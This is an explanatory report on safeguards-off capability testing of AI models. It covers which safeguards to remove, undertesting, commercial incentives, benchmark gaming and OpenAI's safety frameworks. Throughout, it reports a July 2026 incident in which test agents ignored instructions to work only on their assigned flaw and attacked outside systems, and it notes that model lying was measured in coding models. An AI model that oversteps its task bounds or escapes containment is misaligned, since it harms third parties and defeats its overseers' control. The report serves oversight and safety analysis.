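Evaluators should first write down the decision that the score will inform. A company deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs an estimate of the model's full ability. A company deciding whether the finished product is safe to sell needs to leave all safeguards on and have testers attack them. Researchers who want to know whether a new training method worked may only need to compare two versions of a model on a small set of tasks, and such a test is much easier to contain.

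Testers can also use the statement to decide when to stop. If half the tasks already show that a model is over the threshold, the other half will not change the decision. Testers need a separate reason to do very long runs or add thousands of agents.

The team should then list every safeguard on the product and on the test environment, and ask of each whether it would distort this particular measurement. It should remove only those that would. For a threshold decision about hacking, the answers look like this:

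| Safeguard | Would it distort the measurement? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Yes, they can reduce the score to zero | Stop them from blocking, but let them keep recording |
| Trained refusals | Perhaps, depending on how often the model refuses | Count the refusals first; reduce them only if the number could change the decision |
| Product system prompt | Unknown until someone measures it | Keep the rule on staying within bounds; try the rest on a sample of tasks |
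| Review of risky commands | Only if it blocks steps of the assigned task | Keep it, and block only actions outside the assigned target |
| Monitoring | No, provided the model cannot see it | Keep |
| Containment | No, apart from removing points gained by cheating | Keep and strengthen |
| Authority to stop | No | Keep |

A classifier that only records has limited value in a hacking test, because the assigned task is an attack and will set it off. Testers also need a monitor that checks whether the agent is attacking the right target. The review of risky commands could help with this. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that Codex's review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

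The product's system prompt is the hardest case. OpenAI's experiments suggest that its product prompt and harness can greatly reduce attacks on outside systems, but a prompt that makes a model more careful might also make it worse at the task. Whether the prompt has to come off probably depends on which part of it is in question. In ExploitGym, an attack succeeds only if it uses the assigned flaw, so a rule against attacking anything else wouldn't block any attack that could earn a point under the published scoring. General advice to be cautious, or to ask a person before acting, could well lower the score.

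A company can settle whether the prompt has to come off by running the same tasks with and without it. Tasks that the model solves some of the time are more useful than a random sample, because a task that it always fails can't reveal the prompt's effect. GPT-5.5 failed 87 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks even with the filters off, so a random sample would waste many runs. If the scores are about the same, the prompt should stay. If the prompt lowers them, the company has evidence for removing it and knows roughly how much ability it was hiding.

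Nobody should rely on the prompt as the main protection. The July agents already had instructions to work only on the assigned flaw, and many ignored those instructions. OpenAI also tested the product prompt and harness together, so its figures don't show which one makes the difference. But a safeguard that doesn't reduce accuracy is worth keeping even if it is imperfect.

### Testing too weakly

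A company can also make the opposite mistake and test so gently that a dangerous model scores below a threshold that would trigger expensive requirements. There is no public evidence that any company has done this deliberately. Deliberate undertesting would be hard to detect, because weak testing can give a dangerous model the same low score as an incapable one.

The ExploitGym results show how easily testers can unintentionally underestimate a model. Under a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36 per cent. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it kept solving more tasks, with no clear sign of levelling off. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's successes, by contrast, came within the first 30 minutes, so the two-hour limit held back Mythos Preview much more. Each model also had only one attempt at each task.

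The choice of benchmark can hide ability too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that scores were already close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, so those tests could barely show that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. The gap was obvious on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process on 21 of the flaws, while no other model did so on any of them with the standard harness. One other model succeeded on two flaws with a proprietary harness, so the choice of harness can determine whether a test detects any ability at all.

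The EU Code gives companies another reason to prefer a low score. A new model can count as "similarly safe" if it scores no higher than an older one that the company has already shown to be acceptably safe, and meets certain other conditions. The company then does not have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. The Code limits abuse by requiring suitable benchmarks and allowing a margin for measurement error, but the company runs the benchmarks itself.

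Outsiders can compare what companies report about their methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with the Code's elicitation requirements, including details such as flexible token limits in cyber tests. Such a comparison can show that a company used a recognised method, but not how hard its staff tried.

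A board member or auditor can learn more from the failed tasks than from the total score. They should ask how many attempts ended because the model ran out of time, refused, or gave up early, and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. They should also ask whether the company put as much effort into this test as it does when it wants a model to look good.

After July, a company can also defend a weak test by saying that it left the safeguards on for safety. That may be a sound decision, but it doesn't make the result evidence of low ability. If the classifiers blocked every attempt, the company doesn't know what the model can do and should not use its score of zero to place it below a threshold.

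## Finding out what the company gains from the score

A company can order a test for safety reasons and still profit from the result. Anyone judging a safeguards-off run therefore needs to know how its score could bring in money and who would receive it.

### Selling the ability that the test measures

A score leads most directly to revenue when the company sells a product that offers the tested ability. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Fable to the public and as Mythos to organisations it has vetted for cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Sacra, an investor research site, describes the 5.1 generation as the same model with different safeguards and access rules. Mythos customers are therefore paying at least partly for abilities that Fable's safeguards block.

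A score measured with the classifiers off describes Mythos better than it describes Fable, so Anthropic could use a threshold test result to advertise Mythos. OpenAI could do the same for its Daybreak programme, which offers cyber-capable models to approved defenders.

Restricted access is worth most while rivals have nothing comparable. A blog post, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), summarises Anthropic's June announcement about Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical systems. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including some in power, water and healthcare, and expected that many other companies might have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Helping a water company find its weaknesses early is good for public safety and may also win a customer who stays after rivals catch up.

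Most customers never use a restricted model. They are more likely to see the table comparing benchmark scores that a company publishes with a new model. A strong cyber score could help sell ordinary coding tools, because writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing software. Coding accounts for much of Anthropic's revenue, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Government agencies that defend public networks are also likely buyers. These links are plausible, but proving them would require sales records that show why customers bought.

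### How much money is at stake

Anthropic listed its shares in late 2026, so its finances are now easier to see than OpenAI's. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives figures from the prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports the company's last private valuation before it filed to list. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them.

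| Figure | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Interim, treat as unaudited | Cyprus Mail |
| Anthropic operating loss, first half of 2026 | $693 million | Interim, treat as unaudited | Cyprus Mail |
| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Interim, treat as unaudited | Gulf News |
| Anthropic valuation before filing | $965 billion | Price agreed with private investors | Fiegerman |
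| Anthropic valuation after first day of trading | $1.75 trillion | Market price | Gulf News |
| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited, known through the press | Cape Fear Advisors |
| OpenAI operating loss, 2025 | $20.92 billion | Audited, known through the press | Cape Fear Advisors |

None of these totals shows how much a benchmark score contributed. Anthropic's revenue growth offers a hint, but only about the effect of its models' general quality. Revenue rose by about 145 per cent from the first quarter to the second, then by about 47 per cent from the second to the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to models that had become weaker relative to the competition. That may be right, but growth also tends to slow as a company gets larger, and a shortage of computing power would have the same effect.

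Published scores also seem to matter less than the companies' launch tables imply. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier would now be spending roughly $900. Much of the growth therefore came from customers who already used the product and could judge it on their own work. A score may have helped persuade them to try Claude, but it can't explain much of their later spending.

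### Investors, founders and staff

There is better evidence that scores reach investors. In *Anthropic*, an analyst note written before the listing, Rolfes (2026) cited the company's lead on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, when rating how durable its advantage was. This shows an analyst using a score to judge a company's worth, but not how much the score changed the price. SWE-bench Pro also does not measure a dangerous ability.

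Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the listing price, so even a 0.1% change would be worth $1.5 billion. Nobody has shown that a cyber score moved the valuation at all. But a judge should not dismiss the commercial interest in a score merely because the restricted product has few customers.

Some of the people who gain also run the company. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the listing. Each founder's shares would bring in about $250 million at an assumed price of $74, or about $280 million at the final price of $83. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which reduces their personal gain, though a higher price still gives them more to donate. The listing also made thousands of employees millionaires, probably including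 some who run or approve capability tests.

A listing also creates deadlines. Observer reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and amended its prospectus with a price range the next day. The timing may be a coincidence and is not evidence that Anthropic tested the models carelessly, but it gives a board member a reason to ask whether anyone wanted the tests finished by a particular date.

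### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

There is evidence that some companies had an advantage on benchmarks the public thought were neutral. The two best-known cases concern mathematics and chat benchmarks, and neither involved removing safeguards.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI claimed that its o3 model could solve 25 per cent of them, when the best earlier score was 2 per cent. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all except 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive those 50 problems without their solutions.

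Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open. Our World in Data (2026) now mentions OpenAI's funding beside its chart of the scores.

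A company with the answers could train a model on them, which would make the score meaningless. Less obviously, it could try several versions of a model on the problems and develop the one that did best. An Epoch representative, whose statement appears in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. People at OpenAI have said that they neither trained on it nor used it to guide the development of o3. No public evidence contradicts them, but a verbal agreement is difficult for an outsider to check.

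Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model independently. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer rejects the point about incentives. He argues that a lie eventually ruins a scientist's career, but that a technology company may need to mislead people only until it has an unbeatable lead, because by the time its customers find out, they have nowhere else to go.

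Romer's argument depends on one company winning the whole market. Glazer's view of the incentives is more convincing when there are several strong competitors, because customers can leave a company they no longer trust. But Romer is right that a company can benefit from a score before anyone verifies it. It can close a sale or a funding round in the weeks after a launch, while an independent test may take months.

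Romer also objects that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems whose answers it lacked. That would be deliberate cheating. The reserved set protects better against the more ordinary problem of a company accidentally training on answers it has stored.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its operator, now called Arena, turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry statistical model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beats whom. On the usual scale, an AI model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their comparisons.

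In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. Between January and March 2025, they also collected a sample of comparisons to identify models that companies were testing under disguised names. They found 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, the latter shortly before it released Llama 4. Another 16 on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43.

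A company could test many variants and publish only the best one. This inflates the published rating because each measured rating is the variant's true strength plus a random error, and the variant with the highest rating will usually have had a favourable error. Singh and colleagues express this as E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ], which means that the expected rating of the best of *n* variants is higher than that of any one variant chosen in advance.

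The size of the advantage depends on how widely the ratings vary. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Most of the dispute about the paper is over the standard deviation. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. Those results imply standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points, so they can't both describe the same simulation.

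Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. In its own analysis, it found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of only about 5. It also said that the gain disappears as new users vote on the published model.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In both cases the margins of error overlapped, as Arena pointed out for the identical copies. The experiment shows that luck can move a model several places when competitors have similar ratings, but it is weak evidence for a gain as large as 100 points.

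Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy had been public since March 2024, any provider could test models privately if there was capacity, and large laboratories submitted more models because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where many of the paper's authors worked. Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticises, which is a conflict of interest. The authors partly disclose it by describing their own submissions to the site.

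Arena also said in its defense that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison finds this inadequate because the company can see the private scores before choosing which model to release. Arena answers that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the winning variant is better for customers in general, but less so if it is only better at pleasing the site's voters. New votes will correct a rating that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the model suits the voters unusually well.

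Arena agreed to label a model's rating as provisional if the company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. A company that runs a cyber benchmark on its own machines faces no such outside check. It can try many models, prompts and harnesses, and outsiders see only the results it chooses to publish.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

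People can neglect safety work without cheating or intending harm. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measurable tasks gives the worker a reason to take effort away from the others.

Suppose an engineer divides her effort between raising a model's score, *s*, and improving containment, *c*. Her employer can measure the score and pays a bonus of *b* for each unit of effort that goes into it. The employer can't measure containment, so it pays nothing extra for that. If the personal cost of working, *K*, depends only on her total effort, she will choose *s* and *c* to make this as large as possible:

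*b* × *s* − *K*(*s* + *c*)

Without a bonus, the engineer doesn't mind how she divides her time. She will do a reasonable amount of work for her salary and will spend half her time on containment if asked. With any bonus for the score, each hour she moves from containment to the score earns her money and takes no extra effort, so in this simple version she stops working on containment entirely.

Real engineers also care about doing a good job, and most would not abandon containment for a small bonus. But a bonus still creates pressure, and so can the prospect of a promotion, praise from senior staff or a place in the launch announcement for raising the score. Containment that works produces no comparable number, because its best result is the absence of incidents.

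Outside critics describe a pattern that fits this account. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says the companies are moving too fast to do things well. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, says they don't monitor their tests. The same contractor, Irregular, also left internet access open in a test for Meta, whose model then broke into a real company. The theory predicts neglected containment, but inexperience or a misunderstanding could also produce it. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would have to know what the companies reward.

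Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests that employers can address the problem by separating the jobs, so that the people responsible for the unmeasured task don't earn bonuses for the measured one. A containment engineer whose pay doesn't depend on scores or launch dates has less reason to cut corners.

### A worthwhile control that a company would skip

In an example with invented numbers, a control would delay a test at a cost of $15 million and reduce the chance of a serious incident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. An incident would cost the company $500 million and other people $2 billion.

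| | Company | Others | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from an incident | $500 million | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Expected loss without the control (1%) | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| Expected loss with the control (0.1%) | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected saving | $4.5 million | $18 million | $22.5 million |
| Cost of the control | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |
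| Net benefit of the control | −$10.5 million | $18 million | $7.5 million |

The control is worth having because it costs $15 million and reduces expected damage by $22.5 million. But the company pays the whole cost and receives only a fifth of the saving, or $4.5 million. A company that looks only at its own finances will skip the control, even if its staff estimate every number honestly.

The company would decide differently if it had to bear more than about $1.67 billion of the damage, or two thirds of the total. Liability rules can increase its share. A higher risk could also change the decision. For example, if the control reduced the chance of an incident from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent, the company would save $18 million in expected losses and would have a financial reason to accept the delay.

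The risk estimate therefore matters a great deal, and the company usually makes it. An executive who wants to start a test need only believe that the chance of an incident is 1 per cent rather than 4. Before July 2026, few people could have disproved that belief. Now that there have been several incidents at different organisations, an auditor should ask for the reasoning behind any low estimate.

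Delaying a new model could cost Anthropic $15 million in sales in less than two days. The company's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter. Most of that income would continue during a delay, because customers could still use the old models. But if the new model would have increased revenue by 5 per cent, each day of waiting would cost about $9 million in sales. Many delays to tests don't postpone a release at all, so a company that cites the cost of delay should show which release date would move.

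Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that companies may have a profit motive for safety if customers demand it or the companies fear costly regulation. But he argues that racing against rivals can distort this calculation, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### What a high score or an incident can cost

High cyber scores can also lose a company money. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra out of concern that hackers could use the model to overwhelm human defenders. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in its prospectus that security concerns had delayed the training of a powerful new model. Delays like these can tempt a company to test too weakly.

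The delay may have had some commercial benefit, because a company that announces that its model is too dangerous for general release also tells potential customers that the model is very capable. There is no public evidence that OpenAI delayed Astra for this reason, and the delay postponed sales. Still, not every postponement proves that a company acted against its commercial interests.

An incident can bring legal trouble and damage trust. After the July disclosures, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and ordered it to keep its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A senator demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and protesters gathered outside an OpenAI office. These reactions take up executives' time and make stricter regulation more likely.

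Going public could strengthen a company's incentive to avoid incidents, because shareholders can sell as soon as they hear of one. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors, and the first is that its models have taken harmful actions that nobody requested. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, sees a conflict in the offering. In his view, Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

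Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, and so far the financial penalty looks small. Its revenue still grew by about 47 per cent that quarter, and its shares later sold above the expected price range. Its revenue might have grown faster without the incidents, and they were less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But the figures give little reason to think that customers and investors will reliably punish a company for careless testing.

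They can only punish what they know about. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public learned of the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's cases but less so of OpenAI's, which Hugging Face disclosed first. Freedman has an interest in the argument because his organisation campaigns for licensed outside verifiers, but the problem he describes is real.

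On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The delayed training run is some evidence that he means it. A record of tests that Anthropic postponed when it had a launch or a share sale to protect would be better evidence.

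### Records that would reveal a commercial motive

A judge should start by checking who requested the run. A request from the safety team that names a threshold decision supports the company's explanation, especially if it predates the results. A request from the marketing or sales team needs more explanation, as does one from a senior executive that gives no purpose. Safety staff can also act under commercial pressure, so the judge should read the messages that led to the request as well as the request itself.

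Next, the judge should find out whether the company meant to publish the score. Draft launch tables, customer presentations and investor briefings would show this, particularly if they had an empty space for the result before the test began. Companies also publish scores to inform the public about risks, so publication alone doesn't prove a commercial motive. It is more suspicious if the company planned to publish a high score but had no plan to use it in a safety decision. The judge should also ask for every run of the benchmark, including runs on other versions of the model, to see whether the company picked the best result.

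Finally, the judge should ask for the bonus criteria, promotion goals and shareholdings of the people who approved the run or could have stopped it. The judge should also get the release calendar and the dates of any funding round or share sale, to see whether those people stood to lose from a delay. If an approver's bonus depended on a launch that was waiting for the score, someone without that stake should review the decision to proceed.

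## Checking whether the company's own rules can say no

A company with a strong commercial motive can still test safely if its own rules can stop dangerous tests. The rules have to cover tests as well as releases, give someone the authority to refuse, and make that refusal binding even when a competitor is ahead. OpenAI's published rules are unclear on the first requirement and weak on the other two.

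### What OpenAI's rules cover

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and added the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties, on 28 May 2026.

| Question | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal tests? | Partly: it covers planned releases, major internal agents and some models still in development | Mainly released models, and internal use in some cases |
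| Who sets the thresholds? | OpenAI, whose Safety Advisory Group approves the reasoning behind them | OpenAI |
| Who measures? | OpenAI, with outside testers if it thinks the case warrants them | OpenAI, which may consult outside experts |
| Who can stop a run? | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The same people |
| Can OpenAI relax the rules because of a rival? | Yes, on three conditions | It has no clause on this |

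The July run probably fell outside both frameworks. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. The model might still have counted as a major internal agent, or OpenAI could have chosen to cover it during development. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, but OpenAI's August and September posts on its safeguards don't mention whether the group considered this one.

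The Preparedness Framework calls for tests with safeguards off. To estimate what an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI says it will use a version that almost never refuses, the highest settings and the best available harness. The framework has no matching rules for containing such a test. Models at the High level for hacking must have security controls, including isolated workloads and round-the-clock monitoring. OpenAI must also have safeguards against these models acting against their instructions, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", a term it doesn't define. A test that runs tens of thousands of agents in parallel is certainly large-scale, but whether it counts as a deployment is debatable.

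OpenAI had recognised the danger 15 months before the attack. The same document warns that a model at the High level for hacking that could also act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring. It suggests checking for this by testing whether the model can break through a weaker copy of the company's security controls.

The people with authority to refuse a run are also far from the daily work. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so only the chief executive, a delegate or the board can make a binding refusal. The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter. But it will rarely hear about a single test unless someone further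 down reports it.

It is also unclear who now does the detailed risk assessment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The promise to halt at the Critical level

Under the strictest rule in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

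On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical for hacking. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the model's safeguards were good enough for release. The company had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day the release began.

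OpenAI therefore never halted all work on Astra. It can argue that the rating was still provisional in August and that it was still specifying the new controls, but this is hard to reconcile with its other framework, which describes treating models as over a threshold when OpenAI couldn't rule this out. By that practice, the halt should have begun on 7 August and lasted until the new standard existed. The promise also doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard or have an outsider approve it, so OpenAI could decide for itself when it had met the condition.

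OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says the aim is to bring safeguards together across training and deployment.

As of late November, Version 2 still appears to be the latest published edition. In the meantime, OpenAI has released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports.

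OpenAI's practice has changed more than its published rules. On 18 November, it described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A safeguards-off test usually takes place during research, so a review at the end of research could come too late to prevent it. The new edition would fix this if it required approval before a high-risk test begins.

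### How rules have fared under competition

Other companies have changed their rules or interpreted them in ways that allowed a release. Most of the cases below come from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks company safety policies.

| Company | Rule | What the company did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
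| Anthropic | Pause if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready | Dropped the rule in version 3.0 of its policy, February 2026 | It could not bind itself alone while competitors continued |
| OpenAI | Protect against misaligned behaviour in models at the High level for hacking (April 2025) | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without showing that it met this standard | The rule applies only if the model can also act alone for long periods |
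| Google | Test again after a material increase in performance | Released a much stronger Deep Think on 12 February 2026 without publishing new risk tests | It ran on a model that Google had already tested |
| xAI | Do not deploy a model that lies on more than half of the MASK honesty benchmark (August 2025) | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied on 71.9 per cent, a week later | The model was for coding |

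Anthropic's change is the most important because it removed a rule that could have stopped development. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the pause rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made an unreasonable judgement. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

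Dropping the pause reduces the company's temptation to run weak tests. But the company could also have kept the pause and let someone who would not lose anything from it run the tests.

The OpenAI dispute is closer than Gallagher suggests. The framework's list of required safeguards has no condition about acting alone, which supports the Midas Project, but the description of the risk beside the list does include that condition. The commentary on the framework used "probably" when summarizing this rule, so at least one careful reader had found the wording uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports the dispute as a disagreement over interpretation. In practice OpenAI settled it, because nobody outside the company had to agree before the release.

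A second dispute concerns the newer framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. The complaint covers two GPT-5.6 releases and GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). OpenAI denies breaking the law and says it assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. That framework has no separate category for loss of control, the risk closest to what happened in July.

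Google's Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google later said it had run additional safety tests before the launch. That may well be true, and a reasoning score doesn't directly measure danger. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google's internal records would show whether it had.

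The xAI case is clearer, if Gallagher's figures are right. An exception for coding makes little sense under this rule, because coding agents act on real systems and users need truthful reports of what the agents did. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit. An auditor would want to know how many versions the company tried before it got that score.

OpenAI's framework also has a clause that lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's reason is that its own restraint achieves less once a similar model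 is available elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause in its August and September posts on Astra.

Rivals can also affect the decision less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the clause's conditions apply to that judgement. The reasoning also works only for releases. If a rival has released a dangerous hacking tool, one more may add little risk, but an escape from OpenAI's test environment would do just as much damage as before.

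### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first in the July edition with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds.

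Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied largely on public documents and a survey, which five companies completed. The grades therefore depend partly on how much a company discloses, and they can't show whether an engineer on call could stop a run.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. This could make the grades harsher, though it matters less for the ranking. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. The finding about pauses is more useful than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

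*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers 65 criteria for examining the policies themselves. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### Why competitors might cut safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use a simple model to show why competitors might all take risks that none of them wants. Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress equals its capability minus *s*. The team with the most progress wins, and the winner's *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

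A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *d*. To win, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is now the leader's choice. This is worth doing if

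*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

which is the same as *s* > *d* / *e*. The leader therefore can't choose more safety than *d* / *e* without tempting the follower to overtake it. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, or a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that the danger tends to grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Public benchmark scores provide some of that knowledge. Anthropic's reported policy of pausing only with a significant lead resembles the leader's position in their model, since the lead determines how careful the company thinks it can be without falling behind.

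However, the model leaves out much of the real market. It has one race and one winner, whereas several companies earn billions at the same time and release new AI models every few months. In the model, teams also can't make binding agreements, and no court or customer punishes carelessness. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi). Such a body could reduce the pressure if members can verify that the others follow the standards.

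Safety measures don't always slow development. Adding an instruction to the prompt to stay within bounds takes almost no time, and a model that does what its users ask is also a better product.

In other respects the model is too optimistic. In it, only the winning team can cause a disaster, but in July an unreleased AI research model caused the harm. The careless team also loses everything in a disaster, whereas a real company bears only part of the damage it causes.

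### When companies did stop

If competition always won, companies would never give up time or a product for safety. Several did in 2026.

| When | What stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the July incident | OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet OpenAI's new controls | Internal tests of Astra's hacking ability |
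| By 18 August | Two weeks of OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run, until 28 August | The attack and the Astra results |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Its models' intrusions into three organisations |
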